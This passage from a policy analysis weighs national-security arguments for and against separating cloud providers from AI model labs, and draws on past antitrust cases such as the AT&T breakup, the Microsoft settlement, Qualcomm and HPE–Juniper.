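Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, made a related argument about sabotage in The Wall Street Journal in November 2019. The FTC was suing Qualcomm, which makes the chips that connect phones to mobile networks, and several federal agencies had sided with the company on security grounds. Chertoff replied that relying on a "single-source national champion" was itself dangerous, because an adversary would need only one flaw to carry out a destructive attack. Matt Stoller, an antimonopoly writer who agreed with him, disclosed in ProMarket that Chertoff was working for corporate clients opposed to Qualcomm. Chertoff's authority should therefore be discounted as much as that of the former officials with ties to Big Tech.

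IPWatchdog's *Chertoff Op-Ed on FTC v. Qualcomm Misrepresents the National Security Threat* (2019) accepted that dependence on one chip company might be dangerous, but denied that the FTC's case would reduce it. The remedy would have made Qualcomm license its technology to competitors, which the article predicted might leave Qualcomm with less money for research and make it easier for Huawei to dominate. Chertoff's argument supports a remedy only if that remedy produces more suppliers that do not share the same flaws.

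At the chip layer, the variety that Chertoff wanted may count against separation, because integration has already produced some of it. Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in late 2024, according to the Open Markets Institute. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are among the alternatives, and both exist because cloud companies designed chips for their own data centres. If Google had to sell its chip business, the new owner might offer TPUs to many more customers, or it might struggle without Google as a guaranteed buyer.

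### Support from conservatives

The security case for competition has supporters in both parties. In a court brief in the Qualcomm case, the R Street Institute (2019) also warned of a technological "monoculture". R Street later defended large AI firms, but it still accepts enforcement against particular violations, such as the patent-licensing practices at issue in that case.

Ellis and Frederick argue that American technology giants are not national champions. Alibaba and Huawei take direction from the Chinese Communist Party and receive subsidies in return, whereas Washington has no comparable control over Google or Apple. Ellis and Frederick expect more from newer companies that want to do defence work, such as Anduril, which makes autonomous underwater vehicles, and Shield AI, which makes software that flies aircraft without a pilot. These companies show that newcomers can build military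 applications, but they are weaker evidence that newcomers could replace a large cloud provider or a frontier lab.

Ellis and Frederick were defending the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Open App Markets Act, neither of which would have broken up a company. In response to the former officials' warnings about foreign access, they note that the first bill excluded companies controlled by foreign adversaries from its protections, and that both bills would have allowed security measures that applied equally to a platform's own products and its competitors'. They concede that courts and agencies would have had to work out the details, but the officials had ignored these exceptions.

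Mike Davis, who runs the conservative Article III Project, went further in The Washington Times (2025) and urged President Trump to break up Google. He contrasted Google's 2018 decision to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for military drones, with its work on Dragonfly. He also cited the breakup of AT&T under President Reagan, which went ahead despite AT&T's claim that national security required its monopoly. The evidence about Google's loyalties was out of date by then, because Google had dropped Dragonfly and had relaxed its limits on military work by 2022, according to Ellis and Frederick.

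### The risk of a digital monoculture

Corrigan applies the case for competition to AI models, and describes a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses and blind spots. In May 2025, Corrigan thought the American market already looked somewhat like this, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all concentrated on ever-larger language models. If one flaw affects all the leading models, switching between them offers little protection, and if all the labs pursue the same approach, a foreign competitor can surprise them with a different one.

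Corrigan's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models rivalled American ones at lower cost in early 2025. A more varied American industry might have produced such a company first. But Corrigan also says that American export controls forced DeepSeek to find a more efficient method. If so, the cause was a shortage of chips, which could have had the same effect on a company of any size.

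One version of the argument applies directly to links between cloud companies and labs. In a call with subscribers that June, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on ‘Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition’* (2025), Corrigan said that partnerships with cloud companies had let labs keep pursuing scale when high costs might otherwise have led them to cheaper methods. When part of a cloud company's investment comes as computing credits, the lab has little reason to economise. On this view, labs that had to pay the full price for computing would try a wider range of techniques.

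That is plausible, but separate ownership alone is not enough to make research more varied, since OpenAI and Anthropic both built large language models. Corrigan could answer that neither was truly independent, because both relied on cloud companies for money and computing. But Corrigan also granted that OpenAI may have needed Microsoft's investment to stay in business. Cutting such ties could therefore lead to more varied research or to fewer labs.

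Corrigan said on the same call that the argument for national champions had changed, with supporters increasingly claiming that ever-larger systems are the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. If they are right, concentrating money and chips in a few companies has a technical benefit as well as a commercial one. Sitaraman's reply to defenders of monopoly research labs does not fully answer this claim, because even an eager competitor cannot train a model without enough computing power.

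The CSET report concedes more to Big Tech than most writing on this side. It accepts that American leadership in AI would almost certainly suffer if the incumbents declined, but adds that a breakup would preserve much of their capacity in separate companies. Like ITIF, Corrigan grants that more competition can sometimes discourage innovation. He also cites research suggesting that the cloud may be a natural monopoly, a market in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. He therefore prefers rules that ease switching between existing cloud providers over attempts to create new private ones. Separating the cloud from the rest of each company is one of several options for helping independent model developers.

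### What the Vanderbilt blueprint would forbid

Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. His paper *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) includes sample legislation for separation and cites Sitaraman's essay for the general claim that strong antitrust policy helps national security.

Ramzanali describes two security risks. The first is that so much depends on the cloud that an attack or a fault can ground flights and stop government services. Microsoft also used staff in China for nearly a decade to support a cloud product that the Pentagon and other agencies relied on. After Russian hackers got into government networks through SolarWinds software, they exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's Azure to go further, reaching agencies including the one responsible for nuclear weapons. The second risk is that a poorly functioning cloud market could hold back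 American AI.

None of the incidents happened because a cloud company also owned models. The sample bill reflects this by placing separation under economic competition, while its part on national security limits foreign ownership, requires checks on customers' identities and designates the cloud as critical infrastructure. Separation could improve security indirectly if it made cloud companies compete harder, but Ramzanali's examples do not show that it would.

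The ban itself would work as follows:

- **Who it covers.** It applies to any company that sells basic computing infrastructure, or a platform for building software on it, over the cloud. It also applies to whoever owns or controls such a company. There is no minimum size.
- **What they could not own.** They could not own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses an AI model, an AI application or software delivered over the internet. The bill does not name chips.
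- **What counts as control.** Control includes 25% or more of a company's shares, profits or board seats. A beneficial interest means access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions.
- **What they could keep.** A cloud company could use AI to improve its own operations, as long as it did not offer that AI to customers.
- **Staff and timing.** No one could work for both sides at once, even as a contractor. The rules would take effect a year after the bill became law.

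This would be a much larger change than removing Gemini from Google or Nova from Amazon. Amazon's shop uses AI models, so Amazon would have to give up its entire cloud business, and Ramzanali expects a standalone Amazon Web Services. Microsoft would have to separate Azure from Office. Cloud companies could no longer sell AI tools that detect attacks on their customers, but they could use such tools to protect themselves. The staffing rule would also prevent a cloud company and its former model lab from sharing a security team.

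The bill might restrict investments less than Jayapal's ban on cross-equity stakes. Microsoft's 24% stake in OpenAI is just under the threshold for control, and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are well below it. Those stakes could still be illegal if they gave the investors access to sensitive information or influence over strategy.

The bill also exempts private clouds, which companies run only for themselves. Ramzanali acknowledges that this leaves some integration in place and gives Meta's AI data centres as an example. Google could apparently use the same exemption by selling Google Cloud but keeping Gemini, its TPUs and enough data centres to train and run its own models. It would still be an integrated AI firm, but it could no longer rent computing to its competitors.

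## The case for judging each remedy by its security effects

A third group of writers thinks national security should influence which remedy the government chooses and how the companies carry it out, but that it neither forbids a breakup nor requires one. They differ mainly over when to examine the security effects and whether the findings could stop an antitrust case altogether.

### Before a case or after a verdict

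Pearl, who directs CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program and used to work at the White House National Security Council, wants the earliest review. According to 虎嗅网's *谷歌反垄断案背后* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of his essay, the government would carry out two separate analyses when considering an antitrust case over a foundational technology such as AI, chips or data centres. Antitrust enforcers would ask their usual questions, such as whether a company shut out competitors and harmed consumers. Security agencies would examine whether the case, or a particular remedy, would endanger national security. The government would then use both analyses to decide whether to go ahead, when, and with what remedy.

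Pearl would make an exception for security only when the government finds a concern both real and compelling, and would not give important companies a standing exemption. A company would have to name the capability or infrastructure at risk and explain how the case would damage it, and security officials would check the claim independently. It would not be enough to mention China or, in Google's case, to say that losing Gemini would help Alibaba. Google might have to show that a separate lab would get new TPUs later, and that the delay would hold up a particular Pentagon system.

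Pearl thinks neither a concentrated market nor a fragmented one is inherently better for American security, but his argument leans towards caution. He thinks global scale reinforces itself in industries with high fixed costs and long product cycles, so a company that loses foreign customers to Chinese competitors may never get them back. 虎嗅网 objects that Pearl does not explain how market size turns into strategic capability. Pearl also does not say who decides when the two analyses disagree. This is a serious omission, because whoever decides would in effect control enforcement against AI companies.

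Surnow (2026), in *National Security and Competition Policy*, another CSIS publication from the same month, recommends a two-test standard for establishing what an antitrust action would mean for security and whether there is good reason to go beyond the consumer welfare standard. Under the consumer welfare standard, American courts judge business conduct mainly by its effects on consumers, such as higher prices or worse products. Pearl would leave the competition analysis as it is and add a second one, while Surnow is willing to consider changing the legal standard itself. That change could make the law stricter or more lenient. A merger that did not raise prices might become illegal because it left the Pentagon with one supplier, or a court might tolerate a harmful practice because it paid for military research.

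The *AI Antitrust and National Security* project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, focuses on a much later stage, after a company has lost its case. The institute asks what a principled set of remedies for AI labs would look like and when security should be the deciding factor. It does not want to change the rules for deciding whether a company broke the law, and it takes no position on how concentrated the AI market should be.

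The institute is concerned about breakups and also about orders that make a company share data or connect its systems to its competitors' systems. All of these could disrupt systems or oversight that national security relies on. A milder remedy is therefore not always safer. An order to share data gives outsiders continuing access to something that a sale might transfer only once, to a single buyer.

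Gabrielle Tran, who works on the project, explained in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025) that its scope is narrow because antitrust law is about competition and consumers. Courts have treated security as secondary unless it directly affects competition. Tran thinks other bodies are better equipped to judge security in mergers and foreign purchases. The main one is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments in American companies.

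*National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026), a background note by OECD staff for a meeting of competition officials, proposes that competition authorities consider a security concern only if they can express it as an effect on competition. Dependence on one supplier qualifies, because it means customers have lost their alternatives. The note would leave claims that rely on secret intelligence or geopolitical forecasts to the government or a specialised security body.

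Under this rule, competition authorities would treat the three meanings of security differently. They could readily assess whether a remedy would keep services running, since that depends largely on how many suppliers there are and how easily customers can switch. They could consider some arguments about protecting secrets, because security is part of a product's quality. But they would mostly have to leave the argument about staying ahead of China to others.

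### Rules and alternatives before any case

Gertz and Kilcrease of CNAS, who worry about both monopoly and fragmentation, want antitrust guidance that defines acceptable levels of concentration across the AI stack. Companies would then know the limits before making an acquisition or signing an exclusive contract, whereas Pearl's review would begin only when the government was considering a case.

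The same guidance would explain when AI companies may share safety information without breaking antitrust law. This would matter more after a vertical split, when Google's cloud engineers and the Gemini team would need to know what they could lawfully tell each other about an attack.

Laskai and Foster (2024) presume that competition and innovation benefit national security in the long run. They accept that size has practical advantages, such as money for expensive AI research and influence abroad, but think concentration eventually reduces the government's choice of suppliers and weakens its democratic control over private power. They therefore look for ways to get the benefits of scale without a monopoly.

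One option is a narrow exemption from antitrust law, for example for joint research. Laskai and Foster want a regulator to supervise any broader exemption an industry needs. Their model is the Shipping Act of 1916, which let American shipping lines coordinate under government oversight. They consider it largely successful. The OECD staff draw nearly the opposite lesson from shipping. They found that such arrangements led to persistent coordination on prices, and they note that the European Union and others eventually abolished the exemptions. An AI exemption would at least need an end date, since a regulator may not be enough to keep it from becoming permanent.

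Another way is to use government contracts to create competitors. After the Second World War, the government broke Alcoa's aluminium monopoly by selling publicly owned factories to new companies. It later gave contracts and technical help to SpaceX when United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, dominated military launches. The FTC had allowed that joint venture in 2006 partly because it expected government customers to help new companies enter the market. They did, but it took years of government spending. Buying from several AI firms could likewise reduce dependence without a breakup, if agencies were willing to pay for more than one supplier.

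Laskai and Foster's third example is SEMATECH, a research consortium that the government formed with 14 American chip manufacturers in the 1980s, when Japanese companies were overtaking them. The members pooled research and money but stayed separate companies. Independent AI labs could do the same for chip design or defences against theft. They would probably be less willing to share a frontier training run, because the resulting model is the product they compete to sell.

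### What a safer order could require

If the government chooses separation, it can attach conditions. It can vet the buyer, require a security plan before the sale, and require the companies to move systems and staff in stages and keep serving government customers.

*FDI and National Security* (Curley and Feddo, 2022) treats foreign investment as a risk of a Big Tech breakup and CFIUS as a way to reduce it. The committee's concerns have widened over the years and now include, as ProMarket reports, the loss of one of only a few American suppliers, the loss of a technological lead and the exposure of personal data. The sale of an AI lab could raise all three. But CFIUS reviews only foreign investment, so it would not stop an American buyer with poor security.

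A provision of the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires companies in certain mergers, including some domestic ones, to send the Pentagon the filings that they send to the antitrust agencies, according to the National Law Review's *Beyond Antitrust*. Lawyers disagree about how many deals this covers. A court order could avoid that uncertainty by making the sale of an AI lab depend on a security review, whatever the buyer's nationality.

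Vetting can also leave too few buyers, or an unsuitable one. The OECD describes how ENI, Italy's state-controlled gas company, agreed to sell its stakes in three international pipelines. The Italian government considered one of them important to national security, and a state-controlled buyer took part in the sale of some of the assets. The European Commission approved the buyer as independent, but the buyer's links to ENI later raised doubts about that. In Brazil, the state-controlled oil company Petrobras agreed in 2019 to sell refineries. It struggled to find buyers that could run them independently, and the competition authority extended the deadlines. In 2024 the authority let Petrobras keep some of the assets. A frontier lab might be just as hard to sell, because the buyer would need a great deal of money for computing as well as for the purchase.

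A security plan would set out who may access the weights, where the lab will keep them and how it will detect an intrusion. The buyer would have to submit the plan before taking control, while the government could still refuse the sale. Someone would also have to check afterwards that the buyer was following it. Such checks fit poorly with FTC chairman Ferguson's preferences. According to Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0*, he dislikes merger settlements that need extensive monitoring and favours selling a complete line of business to a strong buyer chosen in advance.

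The AT&T breakup is an American precedent for continuity duties, since its final plan included a central control centre for national emergencies. Under such a duty for AI, an agency using a model on the parent company's cloud would keep both services, on the same terms, until it had tested a replacement.

### Separating a cloud business from its model lab

Suppose a court orders Google to give up Gemini, and Google keeps its cloud and TPUs. The following plan only illustrates how the conditions might fit together.

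1. Google lists every place that holds Gemini's weights, including backups, and everyone who can reach them. It also lists the government contracts that depend on Gemini. Security officials check the lists and decide which dangers worry them most. Theft, an interruption in service and slower research call for different precautions.

2. The court approves a new owner. Selling the lab to Amazon or Microsoft would only create another integrated firm, and a foreign buyer would face CFIUS. If no suitable buyer appears, Google can spin the lab off by giving shares in it to Google's own shareholders. There is then no buyer to vet, so officials vet the directors and any large new investors. The lab also has no rich parent, and has to raise money before it starts.

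3. Google and the lab sign a computing contract before they separate. It guarantees the lab enough TPUs to keep training models and serving customers, sets the price, and requires each company to tell the other about attacks. The guaranteed amount falls after the first two years, so that the lab has a reason to find other suppliers. In the ENI case, long-term bookings of pipeline capacity limited how much the sale did for competition.

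4. The lab takes control of the weights before anyone moves them. They stay in the same data centres while the lab takes over the encryption keys and user accounts, and Google's engineers lose their access group by group. The lab copies the weights to another company's data centre only after that site passes an inspection. Google then deletes any copies the lab no longer needs, and an outside inspector confirms it. Both companies may be able to reach the weights during the changeover, so it has to be quick.

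5. The researchers join the lab and the data-centre engineers stay with Google. Security specialists who know both systems are harder to divide. For up to a year, Google's security team protects the lab under contract while the lab hires its own. A firewall forbids that team to tell Google's sales and product staff what it learns. South Korea's competition authority imposed firewalls of this kind in 2023, when it let the Hanwha group buy a naval shipbuilder.

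6. Both companies honour the existing government contracts. Each agency has one number to call when something fails, whichever company caused the fault. Neither company may switch off an old system until the agency has tested the new one.

7. An independent monitor signs off each stage. Google pays a penalty for delays that it causes, but the court allows more time if the monitor finds a security fault. Two years after the separation, officials check whether the harms that Google predicted happened and whether the lab has become independent.

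These precautions would make the separation safer, but some would prolong the relationship the court wanted to end. As long as Google supplied the lab's chips and guarded its systems, it would have a lot of influence over a competitor. A shorter transition would reduce that influence but leave the lab less time to build its own defences. The court would need both competition and security experts to choose the length of the transition well.

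Congress would face the same choice if it separated the layers by law, but there would be no judge to adjust the timetable. For example, the ban on shared staff in Ramzanali's sample bill would end the temporary security contract from the fifth step a year after the bill became law, whether or not the lab was ready. A bill could allow extensions for security reasons, but that would give companies a reason to look for security problems.

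### Could a review become a veto?

Companies under investigation have an incentive to claim that the case endangers the country. Tran expects more of them to do so as private firms do more of the AI research that matters to security, and the OECD staff warn that companies may use such arguments strategically. The term "security" does little to limit these claims. Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control* (2026) says that it has no fixed boundary and expands with the political mood. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) describes the same expansion in the government's control over business deals.

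Security decisions are also hard to challenge. Takiguchi (2026), in *Economic Security as National Security*, identifies two barriers that keep courts from reviewing the merits of a president's decision to block a foreign investment. A decision not to bring an antitrust case could be even harder to contest, because there would be no trial and perhaps no public explanation. Political appointees might also welcome a security argument as cover for helping a favoured company. That worry has grown since the Justice Department's dispute over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, which raised questions about political influence, as Gilman (2026) recounts in *Antitrust at the Agencies*.

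Pearl would demand specific claims from companies and have security officials check them. This would expose a company that had only a slogan. It would do less to restrain an administration that wanted to believe the company, because the officials checking the claim would work for that administration. The OECD's boundary has a similar weakness. It protects competition authorities from judging geopolitical claims, but sends those claims to the part of government where political influence is likely to be greatest.

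The Institute for Security and Technology's approach is safer in this respect because a review that begins only after a court has found that a company broke the law cannot prevent the case. The company's opponents can answer its security claims, and a judge can reject them. McLaughlin (2024), in *National Security and Competition*, found that federal courts rejected security arguments for several defence mergers, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, either because they considered the arguments too speculative to outweigh the harm to competition or because they thought the merger itself would damage security.

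If the security review waits until a court finds a violation, the government may already have spent years pursuing a remedy that security rules make impossible, for instance because no eligible buyer exists. The OECD staff recommend early cooperation with security agencies for this reason. Defenders of an early review can also point out that companies will make their security arguments anyway. Google took its objections to the Justice Department without any formal procedure, and a formal review could at least require the company to put its evidence in writing.

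The two approaches could work together if the early review had less power than Pearl proposes. Security agencies could advise on remedies from the start but could not stop the government from suing. After a verdict, the court would hear their evidence, in private where necessary, and publish as much of its reasoning as it could. Laskai and Foster's presumption would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a weaker remedy for security reasons. If, in a rare case, every remedy that restored competition would seriously harm security, Congress could grant a limited exemption and take public responsibility for it.

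## How security objections fared in past breakup cases, from AT&T to Google

The Pentagon tried twice to stop the Justice Department from breaking up AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. It succeeded in 1956 and failed in 1982. Companies or officials have since raised security objections in cases against Microsoft, Qualcomm and Google, and reportedly in a dispute over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks. The government broke up only AT&T, so most of the evidence on whether such warnings prove correct comes from the telephone industry.

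### The Pentagon's warnings about AT&T

AT&T owned local telephone companies, the long-distance lines between them, a manufacturer called Western Electric, and Bell Labs. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest. In 1953 Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's defence secretary, wrote to the attorney general that a breakup would destroy the manufacturer's "usefulness for the future". ITIF's *Breaking Big Tech Would Help Xi Jinping* (2022) credits this letter with persuading the department to settle in 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay in the regulated telephone business and license its existing patents at below-market rates.

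The licences covered the transistor, and ITIF thinks they helped Japanese and European companies challenge American ones. If so, keeping AT&T whole for the sake of security also had a strategic disadvantage, because AT&T had to grant the licences in exchange for avoiding a breakup.

The letter was also less independent than it looked. Bolling (1983) reports in *AT&T*, a study for the National Defense University, that Harold Greene, the judge in the next AT&T case, cited evidence that AT&T had prepared the letter.

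The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of shutting out competitors in telephone service and equipment. In February 1981 the new defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the attorney general that control of strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network and that no other network in the country could do the job. In April Weinberger's deputy asked the Justice Department to drop the case. William Baxter, who had just taken over the Antitrust Division, had not known about the February letter. He promised to take the Pentagon's concerns into account but also to litigate the case "to the eyeballs".

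The Pentagon explained its reasoning in a study that June. Because AT&T planned, built and repaired the network as a whole, it could reroute traffic or restore service in an emergency without asking anyone. The Pentagon thought that separate companies would have little incentive to plan together, that no contract could make up for this, and that joint planning would eventually almost disappear. It predicted "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect" on the country's ability to rely on its telephones. This reasoning is very close to the argument that one owner can secure a whole AI stack better than several can.

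AT&T offered the study as evidence, and Greene held a hearing on its origins. Pentagon staff had met AT&T employees at least three times and received a box of materials from them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (1981), found that the Pentagon had relied on AT&T almost entirely for the technical parts, and that nobody at the Defense Communications Agency seemed to have the skills to check them. Greene admitted the study because the Pentagon had sincerely held this view since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study.

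### The settlement and the emergency contact

AT&T and the Justice Department settled in January 1982. The department had wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, and Bell Labs, its research arm, but let it keep both in return for giving up its 22 local telephone companies. These formed seven regional groups, each with its own territory, so they did not compete with one another for local customers. AT&T also kept long distance. In the terms used for AI firms, this was a vertical split that left the parent integrated.

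The settlement addressed the Pentagon's concerns in one provision, which required the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies through a centralised organisation. The Pentagon replied in April that the contact had no guaranteed staff, money or authority. According to Bolling, the Justice Department gave security about a third of a page in its 142-page response to public comments, and promised to work with the Pentagon later.

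Greene was more receptive. He called the gaps in resources, funding and authority legitimate concerns and said he would check them when AT&T submitted its reorganisation plan. The job went to Bellcore, which the regional companies owned jointly. *Championing Competition* (Phillips, 2020), a speech by a member of the FTC, describes a group within Bellcore that had to make sure the regional companies could respond to anything from a hurricane to a nuclear war.

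The AT&T breakup took effect on 1 January 1984. The Pentagon had failed to stop it but helped shape how the companies carried it out.

### What happened to the telephone network

Some of the predicted short-term problems did occur. Rudigier (1985), in *Learning to Live With Divestiture*, an essay for the Army War College, reports that the Pentagon's wait for new long-distance service grew from 30 days to 160. Neither the government nor the companies had enough staff for their new responsibilities, and officials had trouble telling which supplier was to blame when a line failed. Some of these problems stemmed from a separate decision in 1983 by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones. It barred AT&T's long-distance business from supplying equipment on customers' premises, which divided responsibility further.

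The government then built a substitute for the coordination AT&T had provided. In April 1984 President Reagan ordered a joint National Coordinating Center. Twelve communications companies sent representatives, who worked alongside officials and had terminals connected to their own companies' operating centers. The center helped in more than forty cases in its first year and began to write joint plans for disasters such as a California earthquake. Rudigier concluded that the breakup had significantly degraded network management, but that the government was repairing the damage.

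Rudigier also found a benefit that the Pentagon had missed in its study. Competing companies were adding satellite, fibre and radio links, which created more routes for messages. To use them in an emergency, the government would have to make the networks compatible. As a regulated monopoly, AT&T had overbuilt its facilities and charged the cost to its customers. It could no longer do so, and Rudigier warned that the government would have to pay for survivability if it wanted competition.

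Four years later, in 1989, a National Research Council committee was more worried, finding that the public telephone networks were becoming more vulnerable. In 1988 there had been three major failures at switching centres, a large cable cut and several break-ins by hackers. The committee blamed a combination of regulation, technology, competition and customer demand. Competition gave companies less reason to pay for spare capacity. But fibre cables and digital switches were also concentrating traffic in fewer places, and would have done so under a single owner.

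Another chapter of the study found that competition's effect on emergency preparedness varied from market to market, according to the National Academies. The study therefore supports the view that competing companies underinvest in backup, but it cannot show how much of the vulnerability came from the breakup. In a 1990 review that NSTAC later summarised, an industry committee that advised the president replied that companies and the government were making substantial progress on physical security.

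Two large failures soon afterwards give a better idea of what separate ownership can and cannot do. In January 1990 a software fault spread through AT&T's 114 switching centres and stopped about half of its long-distance calls for nine hours. The fault was in a feature meant to make the network more reliable. MCI and Sprint, its main competitors, had no similar failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990). But AT&T still carried about two-thirds of long-distance calls, and for the first few hours its operators refused to tell customers how to reach the other networks, so the competitors were a backup only for people who already knew how to use them.

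In June 1991, local telephone networks failed in California, Pennsylvania and the Washington area, where about 6.3 million customers lost service for up to eight hours. Time's *Communications Disconnected, Part 2* traces the failures to faulty software from one supplier, DSC Communications. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems. The local companies had different owners but had bought the same product.

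According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the FCC responded by setting up a council of more than 30 industry leaders and, from 1992, requiring companies to report large outages. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the reports to measure the network's reliability between April 1992 and March 1994. It was available more than 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year for the average customer. Overloads caused 44% of the downtime and software errors only 2%. Kuhn credited much of the reliability to switches that could reroute calls around failures.

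Kuhn counted only outages that affected more than 30,000 customers, so the network's true reliability was lower, and the FCC had no comparable records from before the breakup. The network also did not have to survive a war. But the Pentagon had predicted that the country would no longer be able to rely on its telephones, and eight to ten years after the breakup it still could. The record fits much better with a narrower warning that separate companies will underinvest in coordination and spare capacity unless someone requires or pays for it.

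### Whether the breakup cost America its equipment makers

In a 2019 article, Bateman warned that breakups could weaken the Pentagon's cloud suppliers and also blamed telecommunications policy for the disappearance of American manufacturers of network equipment. Western Electric became part of Lucent, which AT&T spun off in 1996. By the end of 2006 Lucent belonged to Alcatel, a French company. No American company could then compete with Huawei across the whole range of network equipment, so the loss of these manufacturers is the most serious security objection to the AT&T case.

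Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, argues in American Affairs' *Who Lost Lucent?* that the 1984 breakup of AT&T hurt America's telecom equipment industry. Before then, Western Electric had a guaranteed customer in AT&T's local companies, and Bell Labs learned what to invent next from running the network. The breakup ended both advantages, and Ericsson of Sweden and Nortel of Canada each considered it the key to their rapid growth in the United States. Atkinson even says that America would still lead the industry if not for aggressive antitrust policy.

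The chronology fits this view poorly. In 1999, fifteen years after the breakup, Lucent was the largest telecommunications equipment company in the world, with revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees. By 2006 its revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion and its workforce to 29,800. In *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, Lazonick and March attribute both the rise and the fall to the interaction of the company's strategy, organisation and finances.

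Atkinson's own account includes several other causes:

- Lucent set sales targets to keep its share price rising, and it cut research to meet targets for that price.
- After a 1996 law opened local telephone markets, Lucent lent money to hundreds of new telephone companies so that they could buy its equipment. Many soon went bankrupt.
- China protected Huawei from foreign competitors at home. Atkinson thinks Nortel, and possibly Lucent, would still exist if Huawei did not.
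- AT&T chose which businesses to keep. It could have given up long distance and kept the local companies together with Western Electric and Bell Labs. Atkinson thinks Western Electric would probably have survived if it had.

Nortel gained from the breakup and still collapsed. It too sold equipment on credit and tried to push up its share price. ITT, the other big American manufacturer, sold its telephone equipment business to a French company in 1986, when it was in debt and feared corporate raiders.

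The 1984 breakup probably contributed to Lucent's decline by removing a protected market, but it was one of several causes, and management decisions in the late 1990s look more important. Bateman's claim is stronger when applied to telecommunications policy as a whole, including the 1996 law, than to the breakup alone. It still matters to the AI debate because a model lab and a chip team inside one company also learn from each other, and the chip team has a reliable customer. Such harm would take much longer to appear than a network failure and be much harder to trace to a court order.

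### Microsoft after September 11

In June 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, and on 6 September 2001 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek a breakup. The September 11 attacks came five days later, too late to have influenced that decision, but they did affect how the case ended.

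Two weeks after the September 11 attacks, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ordered the two sides in the Microsoft case to negotiate. She wrote in an order that recent events had made the benefit of a quick resolution "increasingly significant" (quoted in Foster and Arnold). Rule, a lawyer who negotiated for Microsoft, told the Senate that the parties worked around the clock for more than a month and signed on 6 November (Rule 2001). Nine states accepted the agreement, while nine others and the District of Columbia continued the case because they wanted stricter rules.

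One remaining dispute was over how much Microsoft had to tell competitors about how Windows communicates with other programs. In May 2002 Jim Allchin, a senior executive, testified that disclosure could damage national security and threaten the war effort in Afghanistan. He later admitted that some of the code was too flawed to disclose safely (Carlson 2002, *Allchin*). The danger in that case was real, but Microsoft's own mistakes had caused it.

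The settlement let Microsoft withhold information for security reasons, but the scope of that exemption was disputed. According to eWeek's *Error in MS Protocol Could Compromise Security*, Microsoft's own researcher Roger Needham thought it needed to cover only cryptographic keys and their locations. Allchin disagreed. The states' lawyer objected that Microsoft would decide for itself what to withhold and would not have to announce it.

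Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement in November 2002 with small changes and refused most of what the remaining states had requested. In 2008 Microsoft published more than 30,000 pages of documentation on Windows protocols that it had previously licensed as trade secrets. This suggests that Needham was closer to the truth: Microsoft needed to protect particular secrets and fix particular faults, but could safely disclose most of the rest. It does not prove that Allchin's warning was baseless in 2002, because Microsoft may have repaired the worst flaws by 2008.

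### Qualcomm: a stay but no ruling on security

The FTC sued Qualcomm in January 2017 for refusing to sell modem chips to phone makers unless they bought licences for its patents. In May 2019 a district judge agreed with the FTC and ordered Qualcomm to stop tying chips to licences and to make its patents available to competing chipmakers, but did not require it to sell any part of its business.

The Justice Department then took Qualcomm's side against the FTC, a step Phillips calls "an extraordinary move". It argued that the order would reduce Qualcomm's spending on research and weaken the United States in 5G, the mobile technology in which Huawei was strong. The Defense and Energy Departments supported the Justice Department. The FTC replied that antitrust law did not allow courts to consider this argument, and that the order would not harm innovation anyway. Outside the court, Chertoff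 argued that depending on one chip supplier was the greater risk.

In August 2019 the appeals court suspended the order while it heard the case, citing both the security concerns and doubts about the law. A year later a three-judge panel unanimously overturned the order on antitrust grounds alone. Phillips, who had opposed asking a larger panel to rehear the case, stresses that the judges did not rely on the security argument.

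The government's warning helped Qualcomm at an early stage, when the court had to decide only whether to put the order on hold. Nobody can say whether the warning was accurate, because the order never took full effect.

Qualcomm had benefited from almost the same prediction a year before the order, when Broadcom, then based in Singapore, was trying to buy it. On 5 March 2018 the foreign-investment committee CFIUS wrote that Broadcom might cut Qualcomm's 5G research and let China dominate. President Trump blocked the purchase a week later. Officials who could act on a risk responded quickly to the claim about research, but the judges who had to decide whether a company had broken the law never ruled on it.

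### HPE and Juniper: security as a reason to settle

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop HPE from buying Juniper for $14 billion. Both companies sell wireless networks to large organisations, and the department expected the merged company and Cisco to control most of the American market. The department settled in June, shortly before the trial, and let HPE complete the purchase on the condition that it sell a smaller networking business and license some of Juniper's software.

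Axios reported the next month that intelligence officials had urged the department to allow the deal, arguing that a stronger American company could compete better with Huawei. By then the department had dismissed two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, later said in a speech that politically connected lobbyists had influenced the settlement.

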